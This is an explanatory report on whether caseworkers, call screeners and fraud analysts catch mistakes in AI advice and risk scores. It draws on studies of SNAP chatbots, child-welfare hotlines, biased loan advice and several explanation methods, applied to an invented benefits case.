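It is hard to measure whether people catch an accurate tool's mistakes, because there are so few of them. A tool that is 95% accurate gives only ten wrong recommendations in 200 cases. RSR includes only those where the caseworker's first answer was right, perhaps eight. If she keeps her answer on five of the eight, her RSR is 63%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 86%. One different decision would change her RSR by 12.5 points. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, only 48 of 736 decisions counted towards RSR, and the interval ran from 51% to 78%.

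A test needs about 42 countable decisions per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an RSR of 0.6 and one of 0.3, according to the usual formula for comparing two proportions. If the tool is 95% accurate and caseworkers alone would be right on 80% of its mistakes, that takes about 1,050 decisions per arm in total. Detecting the difference between 0.6 and 0.5 takes about 390 countable decisions per arm, or nearly 10,000 in total. These figures are optimistic because they treat every decision as independent. Twenty caseworkers who each decide the same 200 cases make 4,000 decisions, but they all face the same ten mistakes, so the result may depend on how obvious those ten are.

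A practical solution is to include more wrong advice than the tool would normally give. With 50 wrong recommendations in 200 cases, each caseworker provides about 40 countable decisions instead of eight. But the tool is then only 75% accurate in the test, and caseworkers who notice will probably become more suspicious of it. The test may therefore overstate how often they would catch a mistake in ordinary work, where errors are rare and attention drifts, and understate how often they would accept good advice.

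Schemmer and colleagues ran an experiment in which 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Their model was 86% accurate, but they chose the 16 reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Explanations that highlighted influential words raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%. RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. Final accuracy was 53.9% without explanations and 56.3% with them. These accuracy figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, because someone who followed all the advice would have scored 50% in the experiment but 86% on a normal run of reviews.

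Gosciak and colleagues set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53% and 100% to see how caseworkers' results changed as the advice improved. With so many levels, the groups were small, and only seven people saw the version that was 73% accurate.

An agency that adds wrong advice can limit the distortion in several ways:

- It can take the errors from the tool's own past mistakes, since errors that someone invents may be easier or harder to spot.
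- It can give one group of caseworkers the tool's normal error rate and check whether they behave differently from the rest.
- It can estimate RAIR and RSR from the test, then calculate accuracy and costs from how often the tool and the caseworkers are right in an ordinary caseload.

Planted errors belong only in closed cases, where no claimant can lose a benefit because of them.

### Settling the right answer

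All of these measures depend on an answer key, and even a few errors in the key can distort the results substantially. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of 200 cases and the tool is right on 190. About six of the tool's correct recommendations will be counted as wrong, along with its ten real mistakes. More than a third of the recommendations counted as wrong would then be correct, and caseworkers who followed them would appear to over-rely on the tool.

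The caseworker who decided an old case may have been wrong, so the decision in the file is not a safe answer key. Gosciak and colleagues had two SNAP quality-control experts independently confirm each answer in their key, which applies to California. For unemployment insurance, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes fifty separate sets of state law, with different definitions and exceptions for similar concepts. A vendor's test results from one state may therefore not hold in another.

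When two reviewers disagree, a third can decide. Chanda and colleagues used a majority of three physicians to settle whether a cited source supported the model's answer. Reviewers should not see the tool's recommendation until they have given their own answer, or they may over-rely on it just as caseworkers do. They should recheck a random sample of the cases where the tool and the answer key agree, as well as the cases where they differ. Rechecking only the differences removes errors in the key that count against the tool but leaves those that count in its favor.

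Reviewers also need to know whether to judge a decision against the file or against the facts. If Dana's employer diverted $250 of her wages but nothing in the file shows it, awarding the benefit is reasonable on the file but wrong in fact. A test of whether caseworkers read a file properly should judge decisions against the file, while a test of how many wrong payments remain should judge them against the facts, which may require fresh inquiries. Even experts will still disagree on some cases. The agency should report how many and leave them out of RAIR and RSR, since a two-to-one majority on a vague rule is weak evidence that the third reviewer made an error.

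### Trust, satisfaction and agreement

Questionnaires are a poor measure of whether people catch more errors, although they are cheaper than testing this directly and vendors often have favourable results. How people feel about a tool is only loosely related to how they use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Even if the ratings had predicted this perfectly, they would not have shown whether the advice people followed was right.

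Satisfaction can also rise without any improvement in the work. In Colorado, adjudicators rated the fact-finding tool built by Magesh and colleagues highly, although they were neither better nor faster with it than adjudicators without it. The fraud analysts were "sure" of their decisions more often with explanations than with the score alone, by more than ten percentage points, but their decisions were no better. In an eligibility tool, such extra confidence could be harmful, because a caseworker who feels sure has less reason to phone the employer.

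Agreement rates record behaviour, and an agency can collect them without an answer key. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the system's advice, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. In the 1,000-claim example, the agreement fraction is 88% with interface A and 94% with B, and the switch fraction is 52% with A and 76% with B. A vendor could present B as the interface that caseworkers trust more, even though its higher figures include 30 more wrong recommendations that caseworkers followed.

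A low agreement rate doesn't show that a caseworker is catching errors either, since one who rejects advice at random will also disagree often. Counting only the claims on which the caseworker and the tool first disagreed doesn't distinguish the two interfaces, because she ends up right on 150 of those 250 claims with each. To see the difference, the agency has to separate the claims on which the tool was right from those on which it was wrong. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported overall accuracy, 10 reported RAIR and 9 reported RSR.

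## How experts handle wrong advice that comes without an explanation

An explanation is worth reading only if it helps staff catch more errors than they would with the recommendation alone. The number they catch without an explanation varies widely. In Los Angeles, caseworkers taking a SNAP test abandoned many right answers when a chatbot suggested wrong ones. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff often overrode faulty risk scores, although nothing on the screen showed that the scores were faulty. The two groups differed greatly in what else they could consult.

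### A SNAP test with planted mistakes

The SNAP experiment by Gosciak and colleagues ran from May to July 2025. The researchers identified common mistakes by agency staff in federal quality-control records for 2017 to 2022, such as disregarding income a household had reported. GPT-4 drafted questions about these mistakes, and quality-control experts revised them. The test therefore covers mistakes made by state eligibility workers, who have more SNAP training than the nonprofit caseworkers who took it. Those caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, and people in their job may help clients with a dozen or more programs. They reported that about half of the questions resembled situations from their daily work. Someone guessing at random would score 20 to 25%.

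Language models also produced the suggestions. The researchers and SNAP experts reviewed several answers to each question and chose the most helpful correct one and, where the models had made a mistake, the most plausible wrong one. The researchers had asked the models for their reasoning, so a suggestion could include a reason, but none quoted the policy. The researchers propose quoting it as a remedy.

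| Chatbot | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of the chatbot | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49.0% |
| 53–73% accurate | 26 | 63% | 57.1% |
| 80–93% accurate | 17 | 87% | 73.2% |
| 96–100% accurate | 51 | 98% | 76.3% |

Even the worst chatbot was slightly more accurate than the average caseworker working alone, so following the suggestions more often tended to raise a caseworker's score, even if she couldn't tell which ones were correct.

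The caseworkers generally could not tell how accurate their chatbot was. At the end of the test, they estimated on average that 76% of its suggestions had been right. The correlation between their estimates and the chatbot's real accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Caseworkers whose chatbot got 21 of the 45 questions wrong were about as likely to think well of it as those whose chatbot made no mistakes.

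The caseworkers didn't become warier as the test went on. They agreed with the suggestions about as often whether the chatbot was good or bad, although Gosciak and colleagues had assumed, in the simulation they used to choose the sample size, that caseworkers would lose trust as errors accumulated. How often a caseworker had followed earlier suggestions did predict whether she would follow the next one. Some mostly followed the chatbot and others mostly didn't, largely regardless of the quality of the advice.

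Community health workers in India did somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), they followed 84.7% of right answers in clear-cut scenarios, but still followed 58.7% of wrong ones. Workers with more experience and education seemed less likely to follow wrong answers, whereas years of experience made little difference to caseworkers' scores in Los Angeles.

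### The under-reliance plateau

Gosciak and colleagues call their main finding the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers improved as the chatbots became more accurate, but they began to lag behind when chatbot accuracy reached about 80%, and the gap was widest above 90%. The researchers attribute this to a lack of trust and the difficulty of judging whether a suggestion is right.

The gap between chatbot and caseworker accuracy is beyond doubt, since anyone with a chatbot that never erred could have scored 100% by copying it. The evidence that caseworkers' accuracy levels off is weaker. Across all the chatbots, caseworker accuracy rose by about 0.57 percentage points for each extra point of chatbot accuracy. People who follow a fixed share of suggestions, good or bad, would produce the same kind of straight line, with the gap widening steadily and no plateau.

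The chatbot's average accuracy was about 11 points higher for the best group than for the middle group. The straight line predicts a gain of 6.3 points for the caseworkers, but they gained 3.1. The shortfall could be due to chance, because the middle group had only 17 people and the margin of error on the 3.1 is about seven points either way.

In either case, a buyer should expect much of any improvement in the model not to carry over to caseworkers. If a vendor raises a chatbot's accuracy from 90% to 95%, the straight line implies that caseworkers' accuracy will rise by a little under three percentage points, and a true plateau would mean a smaller gain.

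### How accurate the advice has to be

The chatbots in the experiment raised caseworkers' accuracy on average, but the effect differed greatly between easy and hard questions. To compare right and wrong advice fairly, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions on which at least some participants received a wrong suggestion. These questions were harder than the rest of the test.

From their figures, one can work out how accurate advice has to be before it helps. Let U be caseworkers' accuracy when they work alone, R their accuracy when the advice is right and W their accuracy when it is wrong. If the advice is right in a share *a* of cases, their accuracy with it is

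aR + (1 − a)W

This is higher than U when

**a > (U − W) / (R − W)**

On easy questions, caseworkers are 75.0% accurate without a chatbot, 85.4% accurate when its advice is right and 29.7% accurate when its advice is wrong. The break-even point is (75.0 − 29.7)/(85.4 − 29.7), or about 81%. If the chatbot's accuracy on these questions is lower than that, caseworkers do worse with it than without it.

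| Questions | Working alone | With right advice | With wrong advice | Break-even accuracy of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

On easy questions, wrong advice lowered caseworkers' accuracy by 45 points, while right advice could raise it by only about 10. On hard questions, caseworkers working alone did no better than guessing, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much.

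Nava's real chatbot correctly answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions and 76% of open-ended versions of the same questions, which are closer to what a caseworker would type. If it were equally accurate at every level of difficulty, 85% accuracy would raise caseworkers' accuracy by 37 points on hard questions and two points on easy ones. At 76%, it would still raise their accuracy by 32 points on hard questions but lower it by three points on easy ones.

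A chatbot's accuracy is unlikely to be the same at every level of difficulty. The researchers obtained usable wrong suggestions for only 35 of the study's 89 questions, and just four of those were easy, which suggests that the models seldom gave wrong answers to questions that caseworkers find easy. If so, a chatbot could be well over 81% accurate on easy questions and much less accurate on harder ones. An agency has to measure its own tool's accuracy at each level, because a single figure from the vendor doesn't show these differences.

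The break-even point also gives a target for explanations. If an explanation raised the share of easy questions that caseworkers answer correctly despite wrong advice from 29.7% to 60%, and changed nothing when the advice was right, the break-even point on easy questions would fall from 81% to 59%.

RSR is only an estimate here because nobody answered before seeing the suggestion. Assuming wrong advice never led anyone to the right answer, caseworkers kept about 40% of the correct answers they would otherwise have given on easy questions (29.7/75.0). The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues kept about 65%.

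Caseworkers found questions harder when the answer depended on the client's circumstances, such as being over 60 or self-employed. They answered 33% of these correctly on their own, 68% with right advice and 7% with wrong advice. These numbers are rough because the test had only four such questions, but much of eligibility work depends on the client's circumstances. Ruth's medical deduction, for example, depends on her having turned 60.

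### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula assumes that the tool's overall accuracy doesn't affect how people respond to a right suggestion or to a wrong one. The steady agreement rates support this for a 45-question test. But over months of daily use, caseworkers would see how cases turned out, and their habits might change.

The 81% threshold for easy questions also counts every mistake the same. If wrong advice mostly led caseworkers to tell eligible people that they don't qualify, an agency that considers wrongful denials worse than wrongful approvals should require more than 81%. The published figures don't separate the two kinds of error, so we can't use them to calculate a weighted threshold.

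The researchers' sorting method probably exaggerates the contrast between easy and hard questions. They used the unaided caseworkers' answers both to class each question as easy or hard and to calculate unaided accuracy. With 31 people spread over four versions of the test, each question had about 16 unaided answers on average, so a question that several people happened to guess correctly would look easier than it is. This makes the break-even point too high for easy questions and too low for hard ones. The 17% figure seems too low, since it implies that a chatbot picking answers at random would improve caseworkers' results.

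Inattention doesn't seem to explain the harm. Among the 79 caseworkers who passed the attention check, the break-even points were 86%, 55% and 16%, close to those for the whole group. On easy questions with wrong advice, they were right only 24% of the time, though that figure comes from just four questions.

Other features of the study make its chatbots look more influential than a real one might be. The study used the most plausible wrong suggestions available and the most helpful right ones. Caseworkers didn't have to phrase a question or pick the useful part out of a long reply. They could also check suggestions only against their own memory. At work, they use search engines, manuals and colleagues, and 63% of them look something up on Google at least once a day.

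### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide whether to screen a report in, which means sending someone to investigate. Since August 2016, they have had a score from 1 to 20, based on statistical models that use administrative records to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home or reported again. Workers see the highest score for any child in the report. When the score for removal is 18 or more, a "mandatory screen-in" label appears, and a call worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

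For a time, a software fault made some database queries return zeros where the records held real entries. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the call workers saw and what they did. They excluded reports the county must investigate by law, leaving 11,802 on which call workers had a choice.

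Call workers had paid some attention to the tool. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. Of the reports whose corrected score qualified them for the mandatory label, they screened in 58% before and 71% after.

When the fault made a score too low, the experts often acted as if they had seen the correct score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They were about as likely to screen in reports that should have had the mandatory label however low the displayed score was, even when the score for removal was more than 12 points too low.

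Allegheny staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They overrode the mandatory label in 43% of the cases where it should not have appeared, compared with 34% of all cases where it appeared. They sent investigators to the other 57% of wrongly labelled families, though some of these families may have needed a visit for other reasons. Below the highest scores, staff screened in reports with inflated scores about as often as reports with correct ones. In a benefits office, an inflated fraud score would cause a false alarm, and the Allegheny results give less reason to expect staff to dismiss it.

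The investigators' findings suggest that the call workers chose well. Among screened-in reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Allegheny County (2024) states that investigators never see the score, so it presumably did not influence their findings.

Besides the score, call workers had the caller's account and could open the administrative records themselves. The fault affected only what the tool retrieved, so a call worker who looked up a family's history found the entries that the tool had counted as zero. The staff also knew how to read those entries because they had done the job without a score before 2016. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

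None of this proves that anyone recognised a faulty score. A call worker who hears an alarming account and then reads a long history of reports may investigate regardless of the score, and her decision will look like a correction of the tool. The child is protected whether or not she noticed the error, but if she didn't, she has no reason to report it, and the fault will keep affecting cases where there is little other information.

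The study also looks back at past decisions instead of assigning wrong scores at random, which would have been unethical. A score counts as wrong here if it differs from the model's own corrected score, which may itself be a poor guide to the danger a child is in. Some scores differed because the records had changed since the call, for instance when staff later identified a different person as the perpetrator. In those cases, the corrected score may include facts that nobody knew at the time, although De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered less than the fault.

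They also mention a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human mistakes had produced wrong recommendations. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too low and discount those that were mistakenly too high. Call workers in Allegheny, however, resisted low scores more than high ones. Experts may be best at resisting the errors they already worry about, which for a call worker is missing a child in danger. Caseworkers under pressure to reduce overpayments might then question a mistaken award more readily than a mistaken refusal, but neither study tested this.

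### A randomised trial of a risk score

Evidence from Allegheny can't show whether staff make better decisions with an unexplained score than with no score, because the county introduced the score for everyone at once. Two trials in Colorado were designed to test this. Douglas County ran a year-long randomised trial of a similar score from February 2019, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a page by the score's developers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report on a later trial in another county, which they don't name but describe as one of the state's largest.

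Grimon and Mills ran their trial from November 2020 to March 2022, and it covered 4,681 children. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For each report, someone read the caller's account aloud, and then a team member, typically the supervisor, looked up the score. Grimon and Mills had assigned families at random, so the screen showed a score for some families and nothing for the rest. The teams could ignore the score, and they made each decision unanimously.

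The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. It was informative but often wrong. When comparing a child who was later removed with one who was not, the model ranked the removed child higher about 76% of the time. Even a child with the top score had only a 48% chance of removal. The model also didn't use the new allegation, and before the trial the social workers practised on examples that showed this limit. In one, a child with no history needed an investigation despite a low score because there was a clear allegation of sexual abuse. In another, a child with a long history did not need one because the new allegation wasn't abuse or neglect under state law.

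With the score available, injury-related hospitalisations among the children fell by six percentage points, or 29%. The teams chose better among children with similar scores, without investigating more families overall or more children with high scores. In particular, they identified children with high scores who later came to little harm.

The teams' meeting notes suggest how a score without an explanation could have this effect. When a score was available, the teams paid more attention to things it left out, such as what was new in the caller's account and which adult had custody. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score reduced the teams' need to search through the family's history, so they could concentrate on the allegation. The improvement was greatest for complicated reports.

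The score may also have corrected a human error. Without the score, the teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children with similar risk factors, but when they had it, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. This result is less certain than the main one because only 3.6% of the children in the trial (fewer than 170) were recorded as Black.

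It is unclear whether the teams did better than the score would have done alone. The algorithm never decided a case by itself, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate what would have happened if it had. They estimate that children came to less harm under the teams' decisions, but the estimates are imprecise. The hospital results cover only the 3,431 children reported in the first year. The researchers had not specified this restriction in advance, but they found similar results for the full sample.

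The trial had no planted errors and measured harm to children rather than whether answers were correct, so it gives no override rate to compare with the 43% from Allegheny. No team saw an explanation with the score, so the trial can't show whether one would have helped further. Six people discussing each case may also notice more than a caseworker working alone.

### Biased advice on loans and jobs

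Staff in Allegheny and Colorado could compare the score with the facts of each family's case. Bias in a model is harder to catch because each biased recommendation can look reasonable by itself.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. According to the study's abstract, participants were equally likely to follow either system's recommendations.

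EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the Joint Research Centre that published the study, adds that the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it. The Lab concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

In an earlier account of the project, EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice. This is compatible with equal rates of following, because people can disregard most of the advice from both the biased and the fair system and still follow each equally often.

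Careful loan officers and caseworkers could miss bias in a model's advice because they see cases one at a time. Suppose a bank's model recommends loans for 70 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women with the same finances. The model has wrongly turned down ten women, but a loan officer who opens one of their files sees a borderline applicant and a plausible refusal. She would have to compare many files to notice the bias. The bank could find it by comparing recommendation rates for men and women with similar finances.

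### What lets an expert notice an error

The studies differ in task, stakes and method, so nobody can be sure why experts did well in one and badly in another. The most likely reason is that call workers in Allegheny could work out the answer independently, from the caller's account and the original records. The Los Angeles caseworkers had only their memory to compare with a confident, well-written reply, and they were much less protected from wrong suggestions, even on easy questions.

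The same distinction applies to Ruth's case. Her caseworker can spot a wrong year of birth by checking Ruth's identification. But if a chatbot misstates the rule on payments to creditors, nothing in the file contradicts it, so the caseworker has to rely on her memory of the rule or read the regulation.

A separate source is useful only if staff open it. Call workers had the time and skill to read the raw records, but an agency can lose both after it buys a tool. Caseworkers may stop opening the file if the agency raises caseload targets because the tool saves time. New staff who always see a recommendation while learning the job may never learn to decide from the documents.

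Staff also need to know what information the tool does not use. The Colorado teams knew that the score did not include the new allegation, so they had a reason to examine the allegation closely whatever the score was. A caseworker who knew that a tool never processes uploaded receipts would have the same reason to open Ruth's pharmacy bills. An agency can tell its staff this once, in training, without explaining any individual recommendation.

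Explanations could strengthen or weaken these habits. The Allegheny tool displayed only a score, not the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that if it had displayed those facts, call workers might have spotted the false zeros. But the workers might also have trusted those facts, stopped looking at the original records, and missed more of the children whose scores were too low.

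## Explaining a risk score by factors, similar cases or changed facts

The following June, Ruth's household applies to renew its food aid, and the state now runs every renewal through a fraud-risk model. The model and its numbers are invented for this example. Ruth's household scores 81 out of 100, and the agency sends any household that scores 70 or more to a fraud investigator. The household's circumstances haven't changed since its first application and it still qualifies for $208 a month, so the score is a false alarm.

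A caseworker who sees only a risk score of 81 doesn't know what to check. Software can explain the score by listing the factors that raised or lowered it, by showing similar past cases, or by describing a change that would bring it below 70. Each type of explanation leads the caseworker to check different parts of the file, and none exposes every kind of error.

### Factors that add up to the score

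A feature attribution shows how many points each fact added to or subtracted from a baseline score. Here, the baseline is the score of a typical household, whose wages match the state's records and whose paperwork is complete. Some tools instead use the average score over many cases.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Typical household (baseline) | 22 |
| State wage database lists Dana's pay as $3,200 a month; the household declared $2,200 | +31 |
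| Someone outside the household pays $250 a month towards its debts | +18 |
| No pay slip for May | +14 |
| Household joined the program less than a year ago | +6 |
| Pension provider confirmed Ruth's pension | −7 |
| Same address for more than three years | −3 |
| **Score** | **81** |

The wage entry is wrong because a clerk typed $3,200 instead of the $2,200 Dana's employer reported. The attribution puts this entry at the top of the list, and Dana's April pay slip is in the file, so a caseworker who compares the two will find the mistake. With the entry corrected, the score falls by 31 points to 50 and the household no longer needs an investigator.

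Attribution works well here because the wrong entry had a large effect and the caseworker has a document to check it against. If the same mistake had added only two points, it could have been far down a list of several hundred factors.

Many tools calculate the points as Shapley values, which come from game theory. The software adds the factors to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. The order matters when factors interact. Suppose the model adds 10 points for outside payments alone, 6 points for a missing pay slip alone, and 32 points for a household with both.

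| Order | Points for outside payments | Points for the missing pay slip |
|---|---|---|
| Outside payments added first | 10 | 22 |
| Missing pay slip added first | 26 | 6 |
| Average | 18 | 14 |

The points always add up to the score, but they don't show how much the score would change if one fact changed. The missing pay slip has +14 next to it, but if Dana sent it in, the score would fall by 22, because the outside payments alone add only 10 points.

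Amarasinghe and colleagues note that different attribution methods generally give different explanations for the same prediction from the same model. The factor at the top of the caseworker's screen may therefore depend on which method the vendor chose.

### Documents that the model never read

When Ruth first applied, she uploaded a letter from the bank confirming that her brother makes the payments from his own account, which settles the question about the $250. But the model uses only database fields, so the letter doesn't appear in the attribution. The caseworker will find it only if she opens the file for another reason or already knows that the model doesn't use uploaded documents.

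The missing pay slip does appear in the attribution because the database has a field for whether each slip has arrived. An attribution can show a gap only if the model's designers planned for it.

Missing information can also lead to a wrongful award. Suppose Dana had started a weekend job in May that paid $700 a month and had left it off the renewal form. The household's net income would be $2,840, over the limit of $2,277. If the new employer hadn't reported the wages yet, the job would have no effect on the score, and every line of the attribution would still be accurate.

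A designer can reduce the problem with little effort by listing, next to the factors, the documents in the file that the model did not use. This list would lead the caseworker to the bank's letter but would not reveal the weekend job, because no document about it exists.

### Similar past cases

An example-based explanation shows past cases that resemble the current one and how they ended. For Ruth's household, the tool might show five earlier renewals with similar values and report that investigators found undeclared wages in four of them.

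If the caseworker opens the old files, she may see that the outside payer in those cases was an employer, whereas Ruth's is her brother. That would show her that the model treats the two kinds of payment alike, although federal rules distinguish them. She may also find that one of the four households won an appeal and nobody corrected the database. A model trained on Michigan's unemployment records, for example, might have learned from thousands of false accusations.

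Similar cases are much less useful for exposing the wrong wage entry. Because the database lists Dana's pay as $3,200, the tool retrieves households whose recorded wages were about $1,000 higher than what they declared. Many of those households probably did hide wages, so the cases retrieved because of the error make the score look reasonable.

The comparison can also mislead even when all the data are correct. The agency knows the outcome only for households it investigated. If it seldom investigated families who got help from a relative, few of them will be among the examples, no matter how honest they were.

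### Changed facts

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have produced a different result. For Ruth's household, it might read, "With pay slips for May, the score would fall below the line." The new score would be 59, and two other changes would also bring it below the line.

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Dana sends in her May pay slip | 59 |
| Ruth's brother stops paying the bank | 55 |
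| The state corrects the wage entry | 50 |

If the tool shows only one change, what the caseworker does next largely depends on which change it shows. If the change is to supply the pay slip, Dana sends it, the score drops to 59 and the renewal goes through, but the $3,200 stays in the wage database and may cause trouble later. If the change is to the brother's payments, the family may think they have to refuse help that the rules allow.

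None of these changes would make Ruth more honest or more eligible. The pay slip changes the score because missing slips often accompanied fraud in past cases. A counterfactual describes how the model responds to a different input, but readers can easily mistake it for an explanation of what caused a problem or how to fix it.

Counterfactuals are most useful for finding factors that should not affect the score. If an otherwise identical household in another neighbourhood would score 65 instead of 81, the agency should have to explain why location matters so much. But someone has to think to request that comparison, because a tool designed to suggest practical steps will not include moving house among them.

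People tend to like counterfactual explanations. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts each saw either counterfactuals or one of two attribution methods. Those who saw counterfactuals gave higher ratings for understanding, trust and satisfaction. These ratings don't show whether people notice when a model is wrong.

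| Error | Factors | Similar cases | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong wage entry | Visible if its effect is large | Usually hidden | Visible if the tool shows that change |
| Bank letter that the model didn't read | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Job that nobody reported | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Points for a payment that the rules allow | Visible to someone who knows the rule | Visible if she opens the old files | Visible to someone who knows the rule, if the tool shows that change |
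| False fraud findings in old cases | Hidden | Visible if the old file records the appeal | Hidden |

### Faithful explanations of wrong scores

The line "+18" for outside payments correctly describes the model, but it gives no evidence about whether those payments are a sign of fraud in Ruth's case. Even a perfect explanation would only describe what the model has learned, including any bad patterns.

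In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) distinguish an explanation's fidelity, which is how well it describes the model, from its accuracy, which is how well it holds for cases outside the model's data. Their tool for explaining a child-welfare risk score once showed missing birth dates for both parents as a factor that substantially lowered the risk. One user couldn't imagine how that would protect a child. The explanation may have been faithful to the model, but only someone who knew about child welfare could see that it made little sense.

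To judge the 18 points, Ruth's caseworker needs information that the explanation doesn't give her. She has to know that a relative's payment to a creditor is not income, and establish from the file that this was such a payment. She also has to know that the model has no field to distinguish a brother from an employer, or she may assume that the score already reflects the difference.

People's own competence seems to matter a great deal. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes experiments that used the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. At classifying bird photographs, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. The researchers suggest that people who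 are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

### Child-welfare screeners and the Sibyl tool

Zytek and colleagues worked for about a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado, who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The county was introducing a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years. The score came from a type of regression trained on 461 facts about the child and family.

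The researchers spent two days watching screeners decide cases without the model. Later they gave three teams the score, without an explanation, for seven to nine past cases each. The teams tended to disregard the score when it conflicted with their own judgement. One team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately. The screeners said they wanted to know why the model had made a prediction.

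The researchers then designed five displays. One listed each factor's contribution to the score, calculated as a Shapley value. Another was a "sandbox" where screeners could change up to four facts and see how the score changed. The other three showed similar past cases, the factors that most affected the model's scores in general, and the typical facts of children with a given score.

The screeners objected to the display of similar cases. They discourage colleagues from deciding a case by its resemblance to an earlier one, because this can introduce bias or become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a team removes a child because a similar child was removed, that decision becomes an example for the next team. The researchers dropped the display before their main test, but county officials thought it could still help reviewers investigate odd predictions afterwards.

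In the main test, 13 screeners used the other displays on seven cases each and completed 73 case analyses. They rated the list of factors as helpful in 91.8% of the analyses, the typical facts in 20.5% and the sandbox in 16.4%. Nobody chose the general ranking of factors. Teams in the county normally spend five to ten minutes on a case, which leaves little time to experiment with a sandbox.

These ratings do not show that the list helped anyone catch an error. The case descriptions were real but the other data were synthetic, so no true outcomes existed, and the researchers did not measure whether decisions improved. They saw no sign that screeners used the explanations to correct the model's logic. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting a prediction was that the score agreed with their own view, which gives no protection when both are wrong.

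Sibyl is more useful as a guide to presentation. The first version listed all the model's factors, and users complained that most were irrelevant, so the next version showed ten at a time. It also merged overlapping entries, such as a child's age and a separate yes-or-no entry for each age group, and replaced "child has siblings: false" with a plain statement that the child has no siblings. The researchers warn that the order of the list could also influence decisions, because people may give too much weight to the factors they see first.

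Some screeners had asked what could be changed about a child's situation to reduce the risk. The model could not show this because its training data contained only associations, and screeners worried that colleagues would take the sandbox's results as advice. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tries to correct such misreadings by pairing an explanation of an applicant's score with a chatbot. When a user draws a conclusion that the explanation cannot support, the chatbot explains why it cannot and adds a second explanation that fits the user's question, while the original stays on the screen.

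### Fraud analysts and two opposite conclusions

In the fraud experiments described earlier, which took place at an online retailer, the researchers knew which transactions had been fraudulent, unlike in *Sibyl*. The explanations showed in red the factors that raised the fraud score and in green those that lowered it. Amarasinghe and colleagues generated the explanations with three attribution methods. TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values, TreeInterpreter follows a transaction through the model's decision trees, and LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around the transaction.

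Accuracy hardly moved with any of these methods, but the share of fraud that the analysts caught was lower in every arm with explanations.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Honest purchases blocked | Cases passed to a senior analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
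| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| With random factors | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |

The fall in fraud caught may be due to chance. About 75 of the 500 transactions in each arm (15%) were fraudulent, so a drop from 49% to 39% amounts to about eight transactions. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the score alone and any of the explanations. Random factors gave the same result as LIME, which suggests that the content of the explanations did not cause the fall.

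The retailer automatically approved about 82% of purchases because their scores were low and declined about 3% because their scores were high. Analysts reviewed only the rest, so the explanations they saw mostly concerned middling scores, where some factors raise the score and others lower it. An obvious data error that caused a very high score, like the one in Ruth's case, would rarely have reached an analyst.

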